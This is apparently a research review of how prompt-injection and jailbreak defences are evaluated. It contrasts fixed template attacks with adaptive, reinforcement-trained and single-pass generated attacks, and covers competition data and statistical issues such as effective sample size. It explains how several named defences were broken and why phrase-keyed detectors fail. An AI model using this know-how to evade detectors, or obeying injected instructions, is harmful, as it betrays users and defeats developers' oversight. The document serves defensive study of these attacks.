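The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who tested any of these defences on that model would have measured a perfect result, but the defence would not have caused it. Some attacks in a fixed set must succeed without the defence for the set to show that the defence helps.

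In Nasr and colleagues' results for Gemini, PIGuard and MELON were the two defences that stopped the template completely, and they also had the lowest attack success rates under search, though the template results greatly understated the danger. This pattern doesn't fit the paper's remark that defences with near-zero rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. Part of PIGuard's resistance came with a large drop in usefulness, since the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with the detector, compared with 74% without it.

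The other five defences did no better. Meta-SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search reached 96%. For the remaining four, the researchers mainly trained a generator by reinforcement learning. The generator revised a text over five rounds in each session, and the researchers updated its parameters using the scores from 32 sessions per item. It succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO, an optimised safety prompt, on all of them against Circuit Breakers, and in every case tested against StruQ, another training method. Data Sentinel checks whether a text distracts a model from a secret test task, but the generator redirected the model to a different task with over 80% accuracy.

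### What the original tests contained

These results bear directly on single-pass generation only if the original tests used text that a language model had written without feedback. Nasr and colleagues describe none of the tests that way. The tests of Meta-SecAlign, PIGuard and MELON used AgentDojo, whose built-in attacks are fixed templates. Data Sentinel's tests used hand-designed attacks and Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the general-purpose optimiser described earlier. RPO's developers tuned its prompt on stored attacks and on others from automated methods. A language model may have written some of those, but tuning on them doesn't test the finished defence on new single-pass text.

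The original evaluation of Circuit Breakers included a weak optimised attack. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that a later team made three changes to that attack and succeeded on every request against both released models. Using an optimised attack in the original evaluation therefore did not guarantee a reliable result.

The re-evaluations leave out a useful intermediate test, in which Gemini would write many injections for each scenario without seeing any results. The search data suggest that this test would have exposed much of the weakness. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful searches took a median of 13 queries without a defence and 14 with Spotlighting. Each round had eight texts, so at least half of the successes came in the first two rounds, and the generator presumably had no results to learn from in the first round. Successful searches against GPT-5 Mini took longer, with medians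 of 58 queries without a defence and 73.5 with Spotlighting, so feedback may have mattered more there.

The evidence on Circuit Breakers is more direct, because the best of the diffusion generators described earlier beat it on every request through repeated sampling alone. The same defence can therefore look very different in template tests and single-pass tests.

### The human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for 40 challenges based on AgentDojo and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions before trying again. They weren't told which defences might be in use. Each challenge had at least one successful participant.

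Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, people collectively succeeded on all and the search on 69%. But the human figure combines attempts by up to several hundred people per scenario, whereas the search ran once. The researchers expect that several independent searches would have done much better. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two.

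The success rate per submission was far lower than the rate per scenario. With Spotlighting, it ranged from 0.4% for one setting of GPT-5 Mini to 43.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without Spotlighting, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash was lower, at 28.8%. Participants may have improved between the two challenges, so this doesn't show that Spotlighting made the agent weaker.

### One label for attacks of very different strength

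Researchers have since begun to test their new defences against adaptive attacks. The word "adaptive" covers attacks of very different strength, as the tests in *SecOPD* by Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) show. They trained three defended versions of the open model Qwen3.6-27B, one each with Meta-SecAlign, reinforcement learning that scores each whole reply, and their own method, SecOPD. They then tested whether unrelated instructions planted in the text the models were given to work on would be followed.

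| Version | Fixed attacks | "Basic adaptive" attack | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.4% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.0% | 2.3% | 61.2% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 0.2% | 9.0% |

The fixed attacks were six templates, and an item counted as a success if any of them worked on it. The basic adaptive attack changed one kind of template to fit the Qwen family's message format, so it was adapted to the base model but not optimised against each defence. Against Meta-SecAlign, the adapted template succeeded on 5.5% of items and the original on 7.4%, so the adapted version was no stronger. A paper that reported only these two tests could have described Meta-SecAlign as robust to adaptive attacks.

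The trained attacker, PISmith, was a small language model. Peng and colleagues trained it separately against each version, rewarding injections that worked. They then froze it and had it write ten injections for each of 1,024 new items, counting an item as a success if any of the ten worked. The attacker received feedback only during training, when that feedback changed its parameters. In the test it sampled repeatedly without feedback, so someone who saw only the test could mistake it for an ordinary single-pass attack.

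The extra tries don't explain the jump for Meta-SecAlign. For ten independent draws to have a 94.0% chance of at least one success, each text would have to work about 24.5% of the time if every item were equally easy, and more often on average if some items were easier than others. The six templates worked 7.3% of the time on average, so a text from the trained attacker was, on average, at least three times as effective as a template.

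SecOPD is an exception because its good result on a fixed set largely held up against adaptive attackers. During training, the defended model answers a text that contains an injection. A frozen copy of the original model then rates each word of the answer as if the injection had not been there, so the defended model learns which parts of its reply to change. Most of the training injections were simple insertions, much like those used for Meta-SecAlign. How a model learns from its training attacks can therefore matter as much as their variety.

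The fixed test ranked the four versions in the same order as the trained attacker did, but it made Meta-SecAlign look much safer than the undefended model, even though the trained attacker broke both almost every time. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo gave a different order. They succeeded 0.7% of the time against the version trained by reinforcement learning and 4.7% of the time against SecOPD, although the trained attacker succeeded far more often against the reinforcement learning version than against SecOPD. AgentDojo uses different tasks, so the reversal doesn't prove that either test is wrong.

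The 9.0% is still a lower bound. It comes from one small generator trained on 100 examples, and Peng and colleagues expect that stronger attacks may break their model. An attacker that learns from rewards also needs some early successes, so it may fail against a defence that blocks nearly every early attempt, even if that defence is not robust. *RAISED* (2026), a study of another defence, ran PISmith, found that it received no useful signal, and therefore did not report the failed runs as evidence of robustness.

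### Results that depend on the attacker's budget

Three re-evaluations of the injection detector PIGuard give a rough idea of how much an adaptive success rate depends on the test. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used an attacker that was told only how many times each injection had worked. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averaged results over six adaptive attacks that had full transcripts of the agent's behaviour.

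| Study | Agent's model | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 28.0% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 3.3% | 33.8% |

In all three studies, fixed attacks almost never passed PIGuard and adaptive attacks often did, though the adaptive success rates varied widely between studies. The highest rate came from the attacker with the most help, which could send 800 queries and received the detector's confidence score. The studies also used different agents and tasks, so the query budget can't account for the whole difference.

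Results against Meta-SecAlign vary even more. PISmith succeeded on 94.0% of items for Peng and colleagues but on only 12.5% for He and colleagues, who gave it 80 queries per case and a single final attempt. He and colleagues also defended a smaller model and required the agent to carry out a harmful action, which is harder to achieve than an unwanted sentence. Readers can therefore learn little about an attack's strength from its name unless the researcher also reports the budget and what counts as success. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that earlier adaptive attacks are hard to compare because they lack reproducible implementations. In that paper's tests, an existing attack broke 2 of 80 scenarios, and the paper's own optimiser broke 6 with 25 queries.

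He et al. ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they chose because the undefended model had already failed on them. On Qwen3-4B, the success rate of the best attack, averaged over the defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Some of that rise may come from the 40 cases being easier to attack. Against the undefended model, the six adaptive attacks averaged 32.1% and the five fixed ones 33.3%, so a typical adaptive attack was no stronger than a typical fixed one. The rise from 3.3% to 33.8% against PIGuard is more informative, because the adaptive attacks removed all the protection that the detector had seemed to offer.

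The paper's own defence, RETA, trains the agent to check whether each action follows from the user's request. With RETA on Qwen3-4B, both fixed and adaptive attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time on average. The strongest attack succeeded in three of the 40 cases, or 7.5%, but with so few cases its true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 20%.

### How a fixed set flatters a defence

One cause is training on attacks that resemble those in the test. A model can learn to resist the examples it has seen without learning to resist other attacks with the same goal. Testing it on those examples, or on close variants, then overstates its robustness.

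He and colleagues compared defenders trained on different attacks. A defender trained only on fixed templates failed on 26.0% of cases when attacked with templates it had not seen, and on 50.0% when attacked with their genetic search. A defender trained on varied attacks from a generator failed on 4.2% and 17.5%. Their full method, which added reasoning and separate rewards for safety and usefulness, failed on 2.9% and 7.5%.

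Attacks from a generator don't automatically provide this variety. In a pilot experiment, the researchers trained a generator only to succeed, and its attacks settled into two patterns. Training a defender on them raised the success rate of one unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. The researchers present this as a failure to generalise, although the average success rate over all five unseen families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. The training did generalise, but much less than a test on the same attacks would have suggested. Their final method also rewards the generator for strategies that differ from earlier ones.

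Single-pass attacks from one generator could cause the same problem, because a defence trained on them might learn only that generator's style. Text from a second generator not used in training would test the defence better than more text from the first.

A defence can also pass a fixed attack set because all the attacks share a surface feature, even if its developers never trained it on them. Suppose a filter blocks all texts that contain a certain stock phrase, and only those. If every attack in the fixed set contains the phrase, the measured success rate is 0%. If a single-pass generator uses the phrase in 95% of its texts and all the others work, one text per goal gives a success rate of 5%, but 20 independent texts per goal succeed at least once on 64% of goals. Repeated sampling can thus expose this weakness without feedback, provided the generator sometimes leaves out the phrase.

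Ma and colleagues suspect that many defences rely on such features, and the results for individual templates in *SecOPD* fit this explanation. A plain inserted instruction succeeded on 23.5% of items against Meta-SecAlign. Adding a command to ignore the original task cut the success rate to 5.6%, but barely changed it for the undefended model. The defence seems to have reacted partly to the command, which an attacker can omit.

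A defence that doesn't depend on wording should hold up better against attackers who can reword their attacks. Ma and colleagues found that five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on GPT-4o-mini. Their adaptive attacker raised the rate against four of them but not against Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacker that learned over hundreds of rounds eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. Ordinary program code that checked replies for secrets before delivery allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such checks work only when the developer can specify in advance what must not happen, and restrictions on an agent can also stop it from doing useful work.

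### A wider comparison of attacks

*OpenRT* by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compares attacks across models instead of re-testing particular defences. It provides 37 jailbreak methods and reports results for 20 models on a standard set of harmful requests. The researchers conclude that safety training overfits to fixed templates, because the most elaborate search methods succeeded almost everywhere while many templates failed on the best-guarded models. Against GPT-5.2, for example, a method that combines known templates succeeded on 7.0% of requests, while EvoSynth, in which several models develop attacks together, succeeded on 99.0%.

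The same template method succeeded on 98.5% of requests against Mistral Large 3, so the templates can be effective, and GPT-5.2 has evidently become resistant to them. But the researchers had no access to the training data, so they can't tell whether GPT-5.2 learned those templates or gained a broader resistance that EvoSynth still overcame. Of the 20 models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average attack success rates, and EvoSynth also succeeded least often against these two, which suggests that their protection extends at least slightly beyond familiar templates.

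A fixed attack that a model's developers haven't prepared for can succeed more often than a long search with a poor strategy. Against GPT-5.2, Mousetrap, which the researchers group with encoding methods, succeeded on 97.5% of requests, while GPTFuzzer, an iterative method, made 9,705 model calls and succeeded on only 11.0%. Mousetrap never succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, where the most successful attack was another encoding method, at 75.0%, one percentage point above EvoSynth.

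### What fixed sets are still good for

A fixed set remains useful as a regression test, which checks whether a change to a system has brought back an old weakness. The developer can replay the same attacks after every update with little effort. If the attacks' success rate rises from 1% to 10%, the new failures are real and the developer can examine them. A rate that stays at 1% is weaker evidence, especially if the developer has used the same attacks to improve the defence. Developers can make the test more informative by keeping some attack families out of training and replacing old attacks with new ones.

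Fixed attacks also represent attackers who write one text and cannot test it against the target. *RAISED* limits its claims to these attackers and treats robustness to adaptive attacks as a separate, open question. Even Nasr and colleagues, who broke every detector they tested, consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. An attack set used to test this should contain what such attackers would write. If they now use language models, new single-pass text from several generators is more realistic than a template from an old benchmark.

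Fewer attackers lack feedback than it may seem. Ma and colleagues point out that someone whose injection redirects payments can count the payments that arrive, even without seeing the agent or its defence. Attackers can also practise on a copy of any published detector. A company that relies on a fixed test should therefore have reason to believe that attackers can neither observe the results of their attacks nor practise on a copy of its detector.

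## How generated attacks compare with attacks written by people

Single-pass attacks can stand in for attacks by people who send one text and never learn the result, but only if the generator writes roughly what those people would write. A generator could miss the most effective attack and still give a good estimate of everyday failures.

Suppose an email assistant obeys 5% of injections phrased as blunt commands and 30% of those disguised as ordinary office requests. If the generator writes nine commands for every disguised request, the measured success rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30%, or 7.5%. People who use each kind half the time would succeed 17.5% of the time. A researcher who knew what proportions people use could reweight the generated results to match, if generated texts of each kind work about as often as those written by people.

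For many attacks, nobody knows the proportions. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) studied injections aimed at language models that detect phishing, and a search of real phishing sites found no clear examples of them. Researchers therefore get most of their human-written injections from competitions.

### The LLMail-Inject competition

In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues describe a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant by writing emails to its user. An attack succeeded if the assistant retrieved the email, no defence flagged it, and the assistant then sent a message with the required address and content. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 submissions, which contained 208,095 distinct texts.

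The participants had much more information than a blind generator has. The organisers told them which defence each level used and, after every submission, which steps had succeeded. Participants couldn't see the assistant's reply, but they were not penalised for failed attempts.

Most submissions still failed. In the first of two phases, about 180,000 of 371,000 emails reached the assistant undetected. Only 7,200 of these (4%) made the assistant use its email tool, and 3,000 got every detail right, less than 1% of all submissions. Emails that a defence flagged triggered the tool more often, in 34,000 of 183,000 cases (about 19%), which suggests that wording strong enough to steer the assistant was also easier to detect.

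The success rate per team was much higher. On the level where attackers had to extract a figure from another email and GPT-4o-mini was the assistant, 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat the text classifier, and 17% beat all the defences combined. Across levels, successful teams made an average of 89 failed submissions before beating the classifier and 506 before beating a language model prompted to spot injections. A few persistent teams raised these averages considerably.

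Abdelnabi and colleagues later reran the detectors on every email that had triggered the tool. The language model caught 99.4% of those from the first phase and 96.5% from the second, while the original text classifier caught 60.4% and 42.5%. Participants had to find new wording in the second phase because the organisers had blocked close copies of earlier attacks and strengthened the defences.

The rules of a competition also influence what people write. LLMail-Inject rewarded teams for solving difficult levels early, while Nasr and colleagues deducted points for every token, which favoured short attacks. Neither competition's entries are a representative sample of what criminals would send.

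### Replaying and rewriting the human attacks

Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the emails unchanged on models that had not been in the competition. The success rate was 58% on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5 with extended reasoning. It was 32% on a version of Meta-SecAlign, compared with less than 5% for attacks from older benchmarks built from templates. Only about 11% of first-phase submissions had triggered the tool during the competition, so the replay rates probably describe emails that had already worked rather than all submissions.

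The researchers also had a language model rewrite successful emails for two new goals. On GPT-4o, 28% of the rewrites made the assistant upload a file to the attacker, and 45% made it delete calendar entries. The rewriting model needed no feedback from GPT-4o, but it benefited from feedback that people had received, since it started with emails that had already succeeded, often after their authors had discarded many failures. To measure what the rewriting model contributed, the researchers could have had it write attacks for the same two goals from scratch.

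In a later addition to the study, GPT-5.4 read successful second-phase emails in batches of ten and compiled 12 families of techniques, with instructions for using them. It then wrote 500 new injections from those instructions, without revising any. Of these, 90 (18%) worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2%) on GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 received no feedback from either target, but the people whose techniques it used had received plenty from earlier targets.

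These two rates can't be compared with the replay rates, because the targets were different. The experiment also lacks a control in which GPT-5.4 writes 500 injections without the list of techniques. If that control also succeeded 18% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini, the human examples would not have raised the success rate.

### Training a generator to imitate people

Attacks written by people are expensive to collect. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, seven experts worked a total of 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attacks, and 386 worked on at least one model, which comes to about $52 per successful attack. This expense is a reason to collect a limited number of human attacks and have a generator produce more like them.

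Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*. One of their tasks was to decide whether a sentence follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. In earlier work, people had written sentences to fool classifiers over three rounds, facing stronger classifiers in the later ones. Sinha and colleagues trained a small language model, T5, on about 16,900 attacks from the first round and kept the later rounds for testing.

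In the first method, direct imitation, T5 received a passage and a correct label and learned to reproduce the sentence a person had written. The second method added a simple classifier that steered T5 towards the correct label as it chose each word. With the classifier, T5 mostly recombined phrases from the human attacks. For example, it combined a sentence about a county's growing population with one about a ski resort into a claim that the resort's population had grown.

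The researchers compared these methods with TextFooler, the synonym-swapping attack described earlier. They checked the labels of 100 texts from each method, then trained a classifier on the human attacks plus the generated ones. The table shows the results, with success rates calculated only over correctly labeled texts.

| Attacks | Correct labels | Success against the original classifier | Accuracy on round 2 after training | Accuracy on round 3 after training |
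|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human attacks from round 1 only | not checked | 78% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| With TextFooler | 51% | 96% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| With direct imitation | 39% | 76% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| With steered imitation | 78% | 78% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Both kinds of imitation succeeded about as often as the human attacks, and training on them made the classifier more robust to later human attacks. TextFooler succeeded far more often, but training on its attacks lowered accuracy on the second round. The gains from imitation are modest in absolute terms, since guessing among three labels would give about 33%. In a second task, hate-speech detection, steered imitation raised the score on the last round from 0.77 to 0.79, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect.

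Similarity to human attacks didn't predict which texts would help in training either. TextFooler's output was closer to the second human round than direct imitation's was, as measured by MAUVE, a statistical comparison of two collections of text, yet it was worse for training. Direct imitation helped in training even though 61 of the 100 labels checked were wrong, but a test set with that many wrong labels would be of little use until people had corrected it.

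The amount of human data also mattered. When the researchers trained the direct-imitation generator on 1,024 human attacks, its texts raised accuracy on the two later rounds to 36.5% and 36.1%. With 500 attacks, accuracy rose on the third round but fell on the second, and with 100 it fell on both. Nobody attacked the newly trained classifiers, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly people would have adapted to them.

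Later projects have copied human tactics more than whole texts. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) describes WildTeaming, a system that found about 5,700 clusters of jailbreak tactics in real conversations with chatbots and combined several tactics in each new attack. Its source material is more realistic than competition entries because these users weren't competing for a prize. However, people may rarely use the combinations it produces.

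Other generators are designed to outperform people. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, OpenAI's GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-Red reads each reply and adjusts its next attempt (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so the 84% is the success rate of an iterative attack. The figure also doesn't measure how similar GPT-Red's attacks are to those that people write.

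The distinction between human and generated attacks will matter less if attackers adopt generators. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) examined security challenges in which only 3% to 5% of users automated any of their work. Attempts to solve a challenge succeeded 69.5% of the time with some automation, compared with 47.6% without it. The users who automated may also have been more skilled, but the results give others a reason to copy them.

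### Differences in style and variety

People can often recognise generated text. In *Fight Poison with Poison*, three students rated 100 human texts and their machine-written counterparts on how human they seemed, from 1 to 5. The human texts averaged 3.73. Texts from a model without special instructions averaged 2.79, and a prompt asking for human-like writing raised this only to 2.99. REACT, the study's method, uses selected examples to guide the generator, and its texts averaged 3.56. The difference between REACT's texts and human writing was not statistically significant, but with 100 texts and three raters who spoke English as a second language, the study could easily have missed a small difference.

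Texts from a single generator can also be much more alike than they appear. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) examined 7,036 injections for *AgentDrift*, a collection of simulated agent tasks written by one open model. Although 99.7% of the injections were unique strings, 28.9% named the same invented internet domain. The researchers attribute such repetition to the single worked example in each set of instructions and to the model's tendency to reuse patterns.

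The model also repeated its ideas. It had instructions to write attacks with six kinds of goal, only one of which was stealing data, but about half of the successful attacks in every category had the agent send something to an outside recipient.

Abdelnabi and colleagues sorted their 208,095 human-written texts into 500 clusters by vocabulary. The 20 largest contained between 1,000 and 3,000 texts each, so no cluster held more than about 1.4% of the collection. A second method left 92,615 texts outside any cluster because they were too unlike the rest. These results suggest more variety than in *AgentDrift*, but the two studies measured different things. Running the same clustering on equally large human and generated sets would allow a proper comparison.

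Collections of attacks written by people also contain repetition. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 competitors and identified 27 strategies. They also found five clusters of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. The largest contained 63 texts and covered 21 of the 41 scenarios. Four of the clusters each came from a single person.

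Training a generator on feedback can make its attacks less varied. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) had a generator write eight attacks for each of 26 goals and measured how far apart the eight were in meaning. The generator was rewarded only for success, and after 24 updates the average distance had fallen by 37% to 39% in three separate runs. Meanwhile, the success rate of the first attack for each goal rose by 58 to 81 percentage points against a fixed target. Variety rose early in two of the runs, so a shorter experiment could have missed the decline.

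Distance in meaning is only one measure of variety. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) measures how many words its attacks share, and *AutoPI* (2026) measures how much of a fixed catalogue of techniques its attacks cover. The injections in *AgentDrift* would score almost perfectly on a count of unique strings but poorly on a count of distinct goals.

### Effective sample size

Similar attacks give less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose that a test contains n texts, each with success probability p. A group of m texts always succeeds or fails together, and the others are independent. The variance of the measured success rate is then

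p(1 − p) × (m² + n − m) / n²

The m² appears because the whole group changes the result at once. If all the texts were independent, the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent texts that would give the same variance as the actual test:

effective sample size = n² / (m² + n − m)

The sample in *AgentDrift* has 7,036 texts, and 2,035 of them name the same domain. If those 2,035 all succeeded or failed together and the rest were independent, the effective sample size would be 7,036² / (2,035² + 5,001), or about 12. With a true success rate of 10%, the standard error would be 8.7 percentage points, compared with 0.36 for 7,036 independent texts.

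This extreme case could arise if a filter blocked that domain and nothing else in the texts affected its decision. Pinjari and Saint-Germain warn that a detector could catch many of their attacks just by memorising the name. A target that ignored domain names might give almost independent results on the same texts. The effective sample size therefore depends on the target as well as the attacks.

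Usually, related texts tend to share an outcome without always doing so. If a test has k texts for each goal, and the outcomes for the same goal have correlation ρ, the formula is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

The table applies it to a test of the size that Tava used, with 26 goals and eight texts per goal.

| Correlation between outcomes for the same goal | Effective sample size of 208 texts |
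|---|---|
| 0 | 208 |
| 0.1 | 122 |
| 0.5 | 46 |
| 1 | 26 |

Tava treats each goal and its eight texts as one unit when calculating uncertainty, to avoid overstating the precision. With competition data, the natural unit is often the team. LLMail-Inject's 461,640 submissions came from 402 teams, so they contain far fewer independent ideas than submissions. Abdelnabi and colleagues count each team at most once per level when they compare defences, and recommend keeping a team's texts together when splitting the data into training and test sets.

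### Training detectors on generated attacks

How a generator produces its texts also affects the defences trained on them. *Fight Poison with Poison* tested this on detectors of machine-written text, using only 32 to 256 labelled examples. During training, a small language model rewrote texts to look human-written, and the detector learned to recognise the rewrites.

One version used a fixed prompt. REACT instead gave the generator two examples with each request, the most human-like and the most machine-like texts in a growing collection. A surrogate trained on the detector's labels selected these examples, so REACT uses feedback from the detector.

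The table shows how often four automatic attacks, including paraphrasing and translation into German and back, fooled the finished detectors. The first three columns give averages over training sets of four sizes. The last two give results on RAID, the hardest dataset.

| Training | DetectRL | OUTFOX | SemEval | RAID, 128 examples | RAID, 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generated attacks | 3.9% | 19.5% | 25.0% | 45.4% | 28.5% |
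| Rewrites from a fixed prompt | 0.9% | 12.7% | 14.8% | 61.8% | 61.7% |
| REACT | 0.4% | 5.1% | 11.7% | 17.0% | 20.1% |

Training a detector on rewrites from a fixed prompt made it harder to fool on three datasets, but on RAID it made the detector easier to fool than if it had seen no generated attacks. This weakness did not show up in accuracy on unaltered texts, which was about 87% for all three detectors with 128 RAID examples.

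REACT's advantage over the fixed prompt seems to come at least partly from how the surrogate chose the examples, because REACT did better with one selected pair than prompts with one to five randomly chosen pairs did. The results with random pairs were also unstable. With four pairs, the attack success rate on RAID was about 20% after training on 128 examples but almost 70% after training on 64.

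REACT also trains the detector to keep its internal representations of human-written and machine-written texts apart. Without this step, the average attack success rate over all datasets rose from 10.0% to 20.8%, close to the 21.4% for detectors trained without generated attacks, so better rewrites alone added little protection. All four test attacks were automatic, so the experiment doesn't show how well any of these detectors would recognise machine-written text that a person had disguised by hand.
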